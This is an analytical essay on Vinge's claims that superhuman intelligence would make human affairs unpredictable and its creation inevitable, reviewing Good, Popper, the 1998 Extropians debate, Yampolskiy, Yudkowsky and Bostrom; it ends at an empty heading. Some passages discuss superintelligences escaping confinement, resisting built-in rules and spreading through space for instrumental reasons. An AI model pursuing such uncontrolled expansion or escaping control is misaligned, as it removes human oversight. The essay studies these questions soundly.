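# The arguments that superhuman intelligence makes human affairs unpredictable and the singularity inevitable

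## Where the two arguments come from and what they claim

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which greater-than-human intelligence comes into existence and people's existing models of human affairs stop working. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the term this meaning in the early 1980s. He made the full case a decade later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, means intelligence well above the best human level across most intellectual tasks.

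Vinge made two claims that people still argue over. The unpredictability claim is that nobody can usefully forecast human affairs once superhuman intelligence exists. The inevitability claim is that if such intelligence is technically possible, competition will ensure that someone builds it, however much governments fear it. The runaway claim, which links the two, is that intelligent machines would design better machines, which would design even better ones, faster and faster. If both main claims hold, humanity faces an event that it can neither foresee nor prevent, and most planning for it is wasted.

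### The texts before 1993

The word "singularity" appears in a memorial article for John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who created much of game theory and did early work on electronic computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these trends seemed to be bringing humanity close to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in one sentence and did not quote von Neumann.

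In mathematics an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so that it settles on no limit as one approaches. On the next page Ulam described von Neumann's way of forecasting history as "a sort of analytic continuation", which is the technique of extending a function beyond the region where one already knows it. That technique breaks down at an essential singularity. Ulam did not mention whether his friend had the parallel in mind. (He did mention that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War came true, and that the calamity he expected soon after it did not arrive.)

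The cause in Ulam's sentence is the speed of technical change in general, not thinking machines. The Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that the historian Henry Adams had reasoned along similar lines half a century earlier. Adams generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration" and expected progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

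Von Neumann also anticipated part of the inevitability claim. His 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* discussed the dangers of new technology, and organism.earth's collection of his quotations includes his reason for thinking that suppressing particular harmful inventions could not remove them. He argued that technologies and the sciences beneath them are so interdependent that, in the long run, only ending all technical progress would work. This reason differs from the one Vinge later gave, and it would hold even in a world with a single government and no rivals.

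The idea of runaway machine improvement comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

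Good also addressed the step from a machine as intelligent as a person to one much more intelligent. The computing expert B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless, since people could produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of average human intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for about double the cost, though he gave no calculation to support this.

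Good's definition does not establish that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" occur, and this gap affects every argument built on his inference. A machine that outdoes every human designer will by definition design a better machine than humans could. It does not follow that the next improvement will come sooner than the last, because improvements may also get harder to find.

Good wrote little about prediction. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was doubting his ability to predict their engineering, not the course of human affairs as a whole. He also did not argue that rivalry would force anyone to build such a machine. He wanted one built, and his paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building one early, though he allowed that it might make the human race redundant.

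Vinge's own first statement came in January 1983, in a short opinion column for *Omni* magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the central passage, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained, as a science fiction writer, that setting a story more than a century ahead now required a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

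The black hole is a metaphor for the failure of a model. The equations of general relativity stop giving usable results at the centre of a black hole, and Vinge expected ordinary reasoning about society to fail in a comparable way. His argument does not require any quantity to become infinite. In a 2001 interview that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, he said his idea differed from von Neumann's because he saw the fundamental cause as technology creating something smarter than human. The outcome would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people.

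### The 1993 essay, step by step

Vinge began with four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. The link between person and computer might become so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might improve the human brain itself. Vinge was more confident because there were several routes, so one could fail and leave the others open. But he also said that the first three depend in large part on better computer hardware, which makes them much less independent than separate routes would be. He extrapolated the hardware trend of the preceding decades and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

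Amplifying human intelligence seemed easier to him than building artificial intelligence, because in humans nature has already solved the hardest development problems. He expected AI software to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. To amplify human intelligence he proposed, among other things, mixed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments and better tools for joint work over the Internet. He noted that most developers of such tools do not recognise what they are contributing to. If he was right, it would be hard to identify the work that a law against superhuman intelligence should ban, because much of it looks like ordinary product design.

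Vinge next argued, by analogy with evolution, that progress would speed up. Animals adapt to problems and sometimes make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection allows, since each variant has to be tried out in the world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that could run such simulations at much higher speeds would create a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. Because the faster progress would presumably include progress in making intelligent beings, each advance would speed up the next. He credited Good with the essence of this runaway process but faulted him for not pursuing its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

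The analogy shows that a new way of searching for solutions can be enormously faster than an old one, because this has happened once. Whether it would happen again depends on how much of invention is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments, factories and other people. Vinge did not try to estimate these shares.

Vinge's first evidence for the unpredictability claim came from science-fiction writers. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out concretely what technology may do, and Vinge reported that they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their grandest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into the unknowable within a short time. Even a civilisation spread over several planets seemed to belong to a post-human age. This is weak evidence, because it records what a small group of imaginative people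 found hard to write, and stories, unlike useful forecasts, need characters whom readers can follow.

A better argument comes from a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-level mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, Vinge's illustrative figure, it would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. Strong superhumanity is a mind that is better in kind. Vinge admitted that this was hard to describe precisely, so he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, and that anyone guessing about the world after the singularity should think about the strong kind.

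The two kinds of superhuman mind threaten prediction differently. A weakly superhuman mind would think too fast for people to keep up, but a person could have had each of its thoughts, so someone with enough patience could in principle retrace its steps afterwards. More time would not help people follow a strongly superhuman mind, just as it would not help a dog follow human reasoning.

Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and to copy, merge, enlarge and shrink parts of themselves as a task required. The familiar notions of a self, and of good and evil, assume separate, stable minds that communicate slowly, through language. So human forecasters might lack the concepts needed to state a correct forecast, as well as the ability to work one out.

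Vinge made the inevitability claim in a single paragraph, writing, "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought progress towards it would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He recalled the law in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* that forbids machines made in the likeness of the human mind. He objected that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also held that people could not reliably confine a superhuman mind or bind it with built-in rules.

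The *Omni* column does not include this competitive argument. Fisher and Severini compared the two texts and found that Vinge already asserted inevitability in 1983, when he claimed to be surer that the singularity would come than of the technical process that would bring it about. He wrote then that this process "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". By 1993, on their reading, he relied on three mechanisms: constant acceleration of technology, an intelligence explosion, and the human desire for competitive advantage. Only the last was new, and it turned a claim about technology into one that also concerned human society. Vinge was convinced of the conclusion before he published this reason for it, so his early confidence rested on something else, though that does not make the reason bad.

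### The three claims as premises and conclusions

Vinge wrote an essay and not a proof, and several of his premises have to be filled in. The runaway claim, which he shares with Good, comes to this:

- R1. People can build at least one mind that surpasses them in all intellectual tasks.
- R2. Designing intelligent systems is an intellectual task.
- R3. Each gain in intelligence speeds up the search for the next gain by more than the growing difficulty of the search slows it down.
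- R4. Therefore, once the first such mind exists, intelligence will increase ever faster and leave the human level far behind.

R3 is the premise that Good left out and that Vinge supports only with his evolutionary analogy. It is also the one that measurement can help us assess.

The unpredictability claim needs different materials:

- U1. Once superhuman minds exist, their decisions will shape the course of human affairs.
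- U2. To forecast affairs usefully, one must be able to model the thinking of those whose decisions shape them.
- U3. Humans cannot model the thinking of minds that are better than theirs in kind.
- U4. Therefore humans cannot usefully forecast human affairs once such minds exist.

The dog example supports U3. Vinge said little in defence of U2, but the argument fails without it, because people might be able to forecast what a mind will bring about without following how it thinks. The argument also requires that the minds in U1 are, or soon become, strongly superhuman.

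The inevitability claim runs as follows:

- I1. Every advance in automation on the way to superhuman intelligence gives a large advantage to whoever has it.
- I2. No law or custom will bind every party that is able to make the next advance.
- I3. Among the parties left unbound, at least one will always take the advantage.
- I4. Therefore, if superhuman intelligence is technically possible, someone will build it.

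The "if" in I4 matters because competition can make people try to create superhuman intelligence, but it cannot make them succeed if that is impossible. The argument therefore gives no reason to believe that superhuman intelligence can exist. Vinge was less careful later in the essay, where he dropped the "if" and called the singularity "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and the possibilities inherent in technology. Fisher and Severini class him with the writers who think a radical transformation of humanity is inevitable, which fits this summary better than the passage it summarises.

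I2 has a different kind of gap. A country that forbids a technology may well hand the lead to another. But in his sentence about governments, Vinge imagines all of them afraid, not all of them bound by an agreement they can enforce. He went from claiming that a ban fails when some countries stay outside it to claiming that any ban fails, without arguing for that step.

The three conclusions are logically separate. If engineers built one strongly superhuman mind that could not design a better one, there would be no runaway, but the mind would be just as hard to predict. If a runaway did occur, but among machines whose makers had successfully fixed their goals in advance and whose growth followed a known curve, forecasters would know a good deal about where it was heading. Competition might also produce superhuman intelligence slowly, through ordinary engineering, with no explosion and few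 surprises. If a treaty against building it held, the inevitability claim would be false, but it would still be true that breaking the treaty would make the future unpredictable.

The two arguments support each other. A runaway increase in intelligence would shorten the time between minds like ours and qualitatively better ones, which would make U3 relevant sooner. It would also increase the reward for getting there first, which strengthens I1.

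The claims of unpredictability and inevitability conflict somewhat. If nobody can foresee anything about the world after the singularity, no government or company can expect to be better off there for having won the race, so a rational competitor would have no reason to take the last step. Vinge's argument avoids this problem because he attributed the competitive advantage to every advance in automation along the way, not to the singularity itself. Each step brings a benefit in a world that is still intelligible, and the last step may look just like the ones before it. He thought the triggering event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it, who would believe they were only adjusting some parameters. But the argument then depends on nobody recognizing the last step in advance. If competitors could recognize it, their fear might matter more than Vinge allowed.

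### The ways out that Vinge left open

Vinge began his discussion of whether people could avoid the singularity by saying "maybe it won't happen at all". He cited two critics of machine minds: the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce, and the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. Vinge conceded that if either was right, the singularity might never come. He perhaps conceded too much to Searle, whose argument is about whether a machine understands, not what it can do. A machine that designed better machines than any human would satisfy R1 and R2 even if it understood nothing, and people would have just as much reason to race to build it.

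The other doubt was about hardware. Vinge described a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992, where participants largely agreed that minds could exist on non-biological substrates but disagreed about how much computing power a brain has. A few thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, in which case, Vinge calculated, computers might fall short by as much as a factor of ten billion. Engineers would then fail to automate the design work that each new generation of chips requires, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Vinge thought the result would be very powerful machines that never woke up, and that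 people would probably see the period as a golden age even though progress had ended.

He also argued that even if the singularity does come, humans start the process, and small things can set off very large events, so people have some freedom to set initial conditions that make the outcome less hostile. He added that it may not be clear which choices would help. This argument is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the unpredictability claim, because choosing better initial conditions requires knowing at least roughly which conditions lead to which results.

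### The restatement of 1998

How strictly Vinge meant the claim is hard to pin down, because his wording varied. The writer Kevin Kelly, in a passage reproduced by Elon University, quotes him as calling his view "very narrow": if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is a small leap to machines that are smarter, and things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In September 1998, after members of the Extropians e-mail list had debated the idea for over a week, he put it more mildly. The selected posts, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), include his reduction of the whole argument to two points:

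1. Superhuman intelligence appears to be a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years.
2. Its existence would yield forms of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than the advances of the past.

This version no longer includes competition or inevitability. The unpredictability claim is now only a comparison, "less understandable", which is far easier to defend than "completely unknowable" and gives a planner much less reason to despair. The definition no longer includes the runaway either. Vinge now listed a sudden transition, a gradual one and no singularity at all as separate possibilities, and said that his two points left the form of the post-human world entirely open. He wrote that he enjoyed speculating about that world, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. The economist Robin Hanson, who had organised the debate,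 complained that the only claim left was that big changes will come with superhuman minds.

Vinge kept the word "singularity", although another member had suggested "horizon" because people who became more than human would see their understanding grow as they advanced. Vinge agreed that it would look that way to them. But he expected the change to be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human, and he doubted that someone who went through it would still be the same person. He wrote that although a child develops from an embryo, it seems odd to describe the child as an embryo that has moved its horizon.

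In the same exchange he ranked the outcomes as if betting on them, though he called the exercise foolish. He ranked first a very sudden transition growing out of finely distributed computer systems. His second choice was that no singularity would happen, because people would never get beyond software engineering as they know it and would fail to manage the complexity of what they build.

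## Can a less intelligent mind predict a more intelligent one?

When Vinge described the singularity to audiences, they usually objected that nobody could build a machine equal to a human mind. The people who debated the idea in 1998 mostly set that objection aside and disputed the unpredictability claim. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to write comments. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them before two weeks of open debate on the Extropians list. In his answers, Vinge remarked that so much resistance on this point was unusual.

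The dispute is over two premises: that useful forecasts of human affairs require the ability to model the thinking of whoever shapes them (U2), and that humans cannot model minds qualitatively better than their own (U3). Supporters have drawn on a comparison with animals, a general argument about future knowledge, and the point that nobody can foresee a better chess player's moves. These arguments support different conclusions, and how much each one shows depends on what a forecast is supposed to do.

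### What counts as a prediction

The physicist Michael Nielsen, one of the thirteen, pointed out that predicting something rarely means being certain of it. He considered an event predictable to the extent that we have reason to give its possible outcomes unequal probabilities. Nobody could be sure before the 1996 American election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the campaign could give Clinton a very high probability. By this standard, he thought it "ridiculous" to claim that people can make no useful predictions about a world with superhuman machines.

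Nielsen's standard for a prediction is low. A forecaster who moves from even odds to 51 per cent has met it, but few people would change their plans because of that shift. The unpredictability claim is about useful forecasts, so Nielsen's definition refutes only its most extreme version, that all outcomes are equally likely. The definition also makes predictability a matter of degree.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to that extreme version on different grounds. He noted that it is a very strong claim, because it implies that we can know nothing about the world after the singularity. If we believed this, he argued, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since we could not tell what any present action would lead to. His argument shows that hardly anyone holds the claim, though not that it is false, because a belief can be paralysing and still be true. Vinge did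 not hold it either. In his replies he wrote that if the transition is gradual, speculating about superhuman minds is "a matter of life and death". He also thought that people could learn from comparing scenarios which symptoms to watch for and which strategies are safest.

Vinge therefore defended two versions. The mild version, which he called "still very credible", is the comparison from his two-point restatement. The strong version is that humans could not know such a world at all. He admitted that his support for it rested on intuition.

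Participants also disagreed about whose predictions were at issue. Alexander Chislenko, another commenter, preferred to speak of a "Concept Horizon" because a horizon depends on where the observer stands. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Michael Lorrey went further, arguing that the singularity always lies in the future because people see further ahead as they become more capable. Vinge doubted whether an enhanced person would still be the same person. He also objected that "horizon" suggests the technological surprises of the past, which ordinary human minds were flexible enough to absorb. Lorrey's argument is also of little help to anyone who has to decide something now, because they need a forecast they can make with the mind they have today, even if a wiser successor will find the world intelligible.

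### Goldfish and insects

The argument from the comparison with animals is that superhuman minds will be to us as we are to goldfish, and since goldfish understand nothing about us, we will understand nothing about superhuman minds.

Hanson replied that minds do not fall on a single scale, with each unable to understand those well above it. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought about anything. But humans acquired general language, and our theories of language, logic and computation sharply distinguish systems that can express a very wide range of claims from far more restricted ones. A mind that can express such a range can describe minds quite unlike its own. Researchers, in Hanson's example, had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. He accepted that understanding the most capable future minds might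 take concepts nobody has yet, but saw little reason to think humans could not develop them or follow an explanation of them.

Damien Sullivan, also among the thirteen, pointed out that a person with enough time and paper can carry out any procedure that a computer can. He concluded that a superhuman mind would differ from ours the way a computer with a large memory differs from one with a small memory, not the way a computer differs from a wristwatch.

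Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and said that over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view of superhumanity had seemed increasingly plausible to him. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person. It would make decisions based on what a vast internal society of simpler processes passed up to it, and from outside it would look like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

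This concession helps Hanson less than it appears to, because understanding a mind is different from predicting it. A person could talk with such a creature and understand it perfectly, yet have no idea what it would decide next, because its decisions would be worked out in a part of its mind that neither of them could inspect. Sullivan's argument has a similar problem. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can describe a procedure for playing perfectly, which is to examine every possible continuation to the end, but no person or computer could finish it. A forecast has to arrive before the event, so a forecaster who has all the necessary concepts can still fail for lack of time or memory.

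Hanson replied that groups of people already understand and manage systems too complex for any one of them. But superhuman minds could presumably form groups too. He also suggested that someone could explain the missing concepts to us, but this requires an explainer who wants us to understand and tells us the truth. Still, Hanson and Sullivan undercut the claim that superhuman minds would be to humans as humans are to goldfish. Humans may be badly outmatched, but probably not in the way goldfish are.

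Hal Finney, a software developer who took part in the open debate, accepted the proportion for the sake of argument and asked what it implies. Since insects probably understand nothing, he thought the fair question was whether the model of the world built into their instincts works when applied to humans. In his post, which appears in the selection by Finney and colleagues, he answered that it works reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, who sometimes try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches do very well living among humans, and often harm us. Their instincts capture the few features of human behaviour that matter to them and ignore the rest. By analogy, humans might draw some simple and correct conclusions about minds whose thoughts they could never follow.

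Finney is right that prediction does not require understanding, and this counts directly against U2. But natural selection fitted his insects' instincts to the world over very many generations, and his examples leave out the species that died out because their instincts did not suit a world full of people. The insects' models also work for what humans do every day and fail for what humans do rarely. Ants, for example, have no instinct for predicting that a builder is about to pour concrete over their colony. People who worry about superhuman minds mostly want to predict rare, harmful actions like this.

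### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more general argument, which he set out in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper was attacking historicism, the doctrine that social science should find laws of history and use them to foretell its course. In brief:

- P1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
- P2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
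- P3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

The argument for P2 is logical. If I could tell you the full content of a discovery today that someone will make next year, I would already have made it. Popper held that no scientific predictor, including a calculating machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them.

Vinge's claim looks like a special case of Popper's argument. If superhuman minds produce a great deal of new knowledge, and new knowledge cannot be foreseen, then the world they shape will be unforeseeable. But this argument does not depend on superhuman intelligence. It applied just as well in 1800, and people have made useful forecasts since then. Popper did not think he had ruled out every social prediction; an economist could still predict that certain developments will follow if certain conditions hold.

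P2 is also true only of the content of discoveries. A medical researcher may have good reason to expect a vaccine within ten years without knowing what will be in it, and for many purposes the date is what matters. A follower of Popper can reply that such forecasts work only for small additions to knowledge in existing fields. In 1900 an engineer could have foreseen faster ships, but nobody could have foreseen the questions that led to quantum computing. This seems right, and it means the argument can be used more modestly, to explain why forecasts become outdated.

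Suppose a typical forecast about society stays useful for thirty years, because enough new knowledge builds up in that time to make it obsolete. If knowledge grew ten times as fast, the forecast would last three years. If it grew a thousand times as fast, the forecast would last about eleven days. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how faster discovery alone could make the future seem like Vinge's opaque wall, even if what is knowable in principle stayed the same.

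The calculation assumes that discoveries change human affairs as fast as they are made. In the open debate, Finney and colleagues discussed a future in which ideas leave the laboratories far faster than society can absorb them. Hanson answered that economies have long had more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate of absorption has been the limit. If so, the useful life of forecasts would shrink by much less than discovery speeds up. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that minds beyond our view would still depend on the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge disagreed, because he thought they would soon have their own infrastructure. If he was right, human slowness would keep forecasts about human institutions reliable for a while, but not forecasts about the world around those institutions.

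### Foreseeing a better player's moves

The simplest argument for unpredictability comes from chess. If you could always predict a grandmaster's next move, you could make those moves yourself and play as well as a grandmaster. You cannot play that well, so you cannot always predict the moves. Popper's argument about discoveries has the same structure, since fully predicting a discovery or a good move already amounts to finding it.

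The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned this into a proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, calls an intelligent system unpredictable if people who know its final goals still cannot foresee, exactly and every time, which steps it will choose in pursuing them. He then argues by contradiction:

- Y1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
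- Y2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
- Y3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
- Y4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition in Y1 is false.

The first thing to notice is how little the conclusion covers. To deny that someone can predict all of a system's decisions is to say that there is at least one she gets wrong. Many decisions of a very strong player are easy to foresee. When a king is in check and only one legal move is available, a beginner predicts the world champion perfectly. For all the proof shows, a person might foresee 99 per cent of what a superintelligence does. (The remaining one per cent might of course contain everything that mattered.)

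The step from Y2 to Y3 is also doubtful, because people can predict a decision without doing the thinking behind it. If a chess program always plays the same move in the same position, you can install a second copy and run it slightly ahead of the first. You then know every move in advance and can match the program's play by repeating the copy's moves, but you are no better at chess than before. Yampolskiy could answer that you and the copy together are as smart as the program. You are, but Y4 is only the claim that a superintelligence is smarter than any person, not that it is smarter than a person with a copy of it, so the contradiction disappears.

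Running a copy of a superintelligence is little help in forecasting the world after the singularity, because a superintelligence must exist before anyone can copy it, and by then the singularity has already happened. The proof does not hold for all possible predictors, but the idea behind it holds for unaided humans, who will not foresee every step of a mind that plans better than they do.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever behave in some given way. Because the theorem only covers methods that must work for every program, it doesn't limit what programmers might prove about one well-chosen design. They already prove that particular programs will never do particular things.

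None of this bears on whether people can predict where a superintelligence's actions will lead, and Yampolskiy doesn't claim that it does. He writes that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, and that we can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied simple simulated systems whose detailed future can be found only by running them step by step. They found that they could predict some of these systems by describing them in less detail.

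Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible doesn't follow from his proof. In chess, a bishop that starts on a light square can never reach a dark one, and you can know this without predicting any of the player's moves, however brilliant the player. If someone could similarly show that a machine's design ruled out a certain kind of harm, we wouldn't need to predict its individual actions to know it would never cause that harm. Whether anyone can show this about a superintelligence is a separate and difficult question.

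### Moves and results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who was the most enthusiastic of the thirteen commenters, once held a view closer to the strong version of Vinge's claim than Vinge's own. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he told the list that his concept of the singularity included unknowability. Ten years later he gave what is probably the most important reply to that version of the claim.

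In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what he believes when he believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than some ordinary grandmaster. He is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both, the best one he can find. But his belief does imply that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. Yudkowsky compares this with being driven to the airport by a friend in a city he doesn't know. He can predict that the car will reach the airport without being able to predict any of its turns, and he would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another part of the city and took an entirely different route.

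To make this prediction, Yudkowsky has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. He does not need to be as good at navigation as the friend. In general, a predictor needs to know the agent's goal and have reason to think that the agent can reach it in its surroundings.

A reader who commented on the essay thought the situation less remarkable than Yudkowsky did. If you set a thermostat to 20 degrees, you can predict the temperature of the room for months, although you can't predict when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many guests you have. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat switches the heating on and off as needed to maintain it. The example shows that the effect doesn't depend on genius. But a thermostat's designer knows exactly what it is built to do and how powerful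 the heater is.

An earlier essay, *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), explains how this differs from ordinary randomness. Suppose Yudkowsky assigns a probability to each of Kasparov's possible moves, and a machine then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. He is exactly as uncertain about the machine's next move as about Kasparov's, but the machine is a far weaker opponent because it will sometimes play a dreadful move that Kasparov would never play. One reader added that if your opponent moves completely at random, its moves will also surprise you, but each surprise should make you more confident that you will win. To infer anything about the outcome from your surprise, you therefore have to know what kind of process is producing the moves.

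Later writers call this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital, a website of essays on mathematics and AI, which explains that as a program becomes more intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. Naming this after Vinge is slightly odd, since Arbital presents it as a rejection of the view that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own.

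Chess ratings let us put numbers on the difference. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the system expects the stronger player to score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so with a lead of 800 points they are 100 to 1 and E is about 0.99. If we ignore draws, we can treat E as the probability of winning. The uncertainty about the result, measured in bits, is then

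H = −E log₂ E − (1 − E) log₂ (1 − E).

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Uncertainty about the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

Suppose an onlooker can narrow the stronger player's next move down to three possibilities but has no idea which is best. His uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, at every turn. Over forty moves this adds up to about 63 bits, or some 12 billion billion equally likely sequences of moves. Yet his uncertainty about who wins remains 0.08 bits, so nearly all the things he cannot predict make no difference to the result.

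Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that the surprise a system causes grows with the gap in intelligence between it and the person predicting it. That may be true of moves, but the table shows that results become less surprising as the gap grows, at least when the forecaster knows that the stronger player is trying to beat the weaker one.

### Prediction from goals

If goals and competence are enough to predict results, someone who knew what a superintelligence wanted could predict much about the future. Bostrom made this argument in a 1998 comment that Yampolskiy quotes at length. He reasoned that people will create the first superintelligences, so people should be able to influence their values. The superintelligences will have technology advanced enough to make the world fit those values closely. Someone could therefore predict what the world will look like by working out what values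 the creators are likely to have. In Bostrom's account, each plausible value defines an "attractor", a state of the world that contains as much of the valued thing as possible, and events will tend to settle into one of these states. He called this the track hypothesis, because once history is on one of the tracks it continues to the end.

The hypothesis turns an open-ended question into a choice from a fairly short list, but it depends on three conditions. First, the makers must succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom saw that they might fail by accident, but he treated this as a case of serious error. Second, the machine must keep its basic values as it grows more capable. Bostrom expected this because he saw no reason why intelligence alone should make a mind rebel. Third, nobody else can have enough power to change the course the machine sets for the world. Bostrom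 suspected that there would not be several independent powers. If any of these conditions fails, we can predict much less from the makers' values.

Even if all its assumptions hold, a forecast of a superintelligence's behaviour may be hard to interpret. Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence that wants as much pleasure in the universe as possible. We might be certain of this goal yet unable to work out which arrangement of matter would achieve it, or to imagine living in that world. He accepted that posthumans could in this sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but denied that this would stop us from usefully predicting many aspects of their behaviour.

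We can predict some of an agent's behavior without knowing its goals, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. A capable agent will probably pursue them whatever it ultimately wants. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence. Another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, from Arbital, describes finding a giant alien machine whose purpose we don't know. If it has superconducting cables, we can guess that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, even if we don't know what the electricity was for. Bostrom's most confident prediction in 1998 was of this sort. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, presumably because matter and energy serve nearly every goal.

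Here the forecaster must assume that the agent has lasting goals and plans for them, that those goals don't have a natural stopping point, and that the agent has no easier way to satisfy them. A machine whose only goal was to solve one equation might do so and switch itself off. Forecasters can use this method to predict that an agent will want energy, but not what it will do with the energy, so the method can support a warning much more easily than a description of a society.

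### Limits that hold for every mind

Nielsen proposed another approach, asking what superhuman minds could not do and setting aside their goals and thoughts. Some people had concluded that there is no point in thinking about the singularity, because anything the laws of physics allow will become possible after it. Nielsen replied that even if the premise were true, we don't know very well what the laws of physics allow, and finding out would be a way of making predictions.

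He gave examples. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no technology will ever allow faster-than-light signals. In 1982 two groups of researchers used facts available since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Mathematicians have also proved that no ordinary computer can efficiently solve every case of a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, however intelligent its programmer.

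Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if a human can state it and objectively measure success. He later agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that are unattainable.

Exclusions like these are only as reliable as our knowledge of the rules. We can be sure a bishop will stay on its colour because we know everything about how a bishop may move. We understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no mind will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents, but we don't understand human psychology that well. An agent that knows facts we don't could succeed by a route we would not recognise as promising even if we saw it beforehand. The essays Yampolskiy quotes add a historical reason for caution. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth could do, though their brains were the same, and it would be surprising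 if ours were the first generation to have found all the true laws.

Nielsen also wasn't sure that his method could predict much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, which he noted people find hard to forecast even for their own society. Since the unpredictability claim is about human affairs, physical limits address only a small part of it. Knowing that nothing travels faster than light, for example, doesn't help a government decide what to do about pensions.

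### From the chessboard to the world

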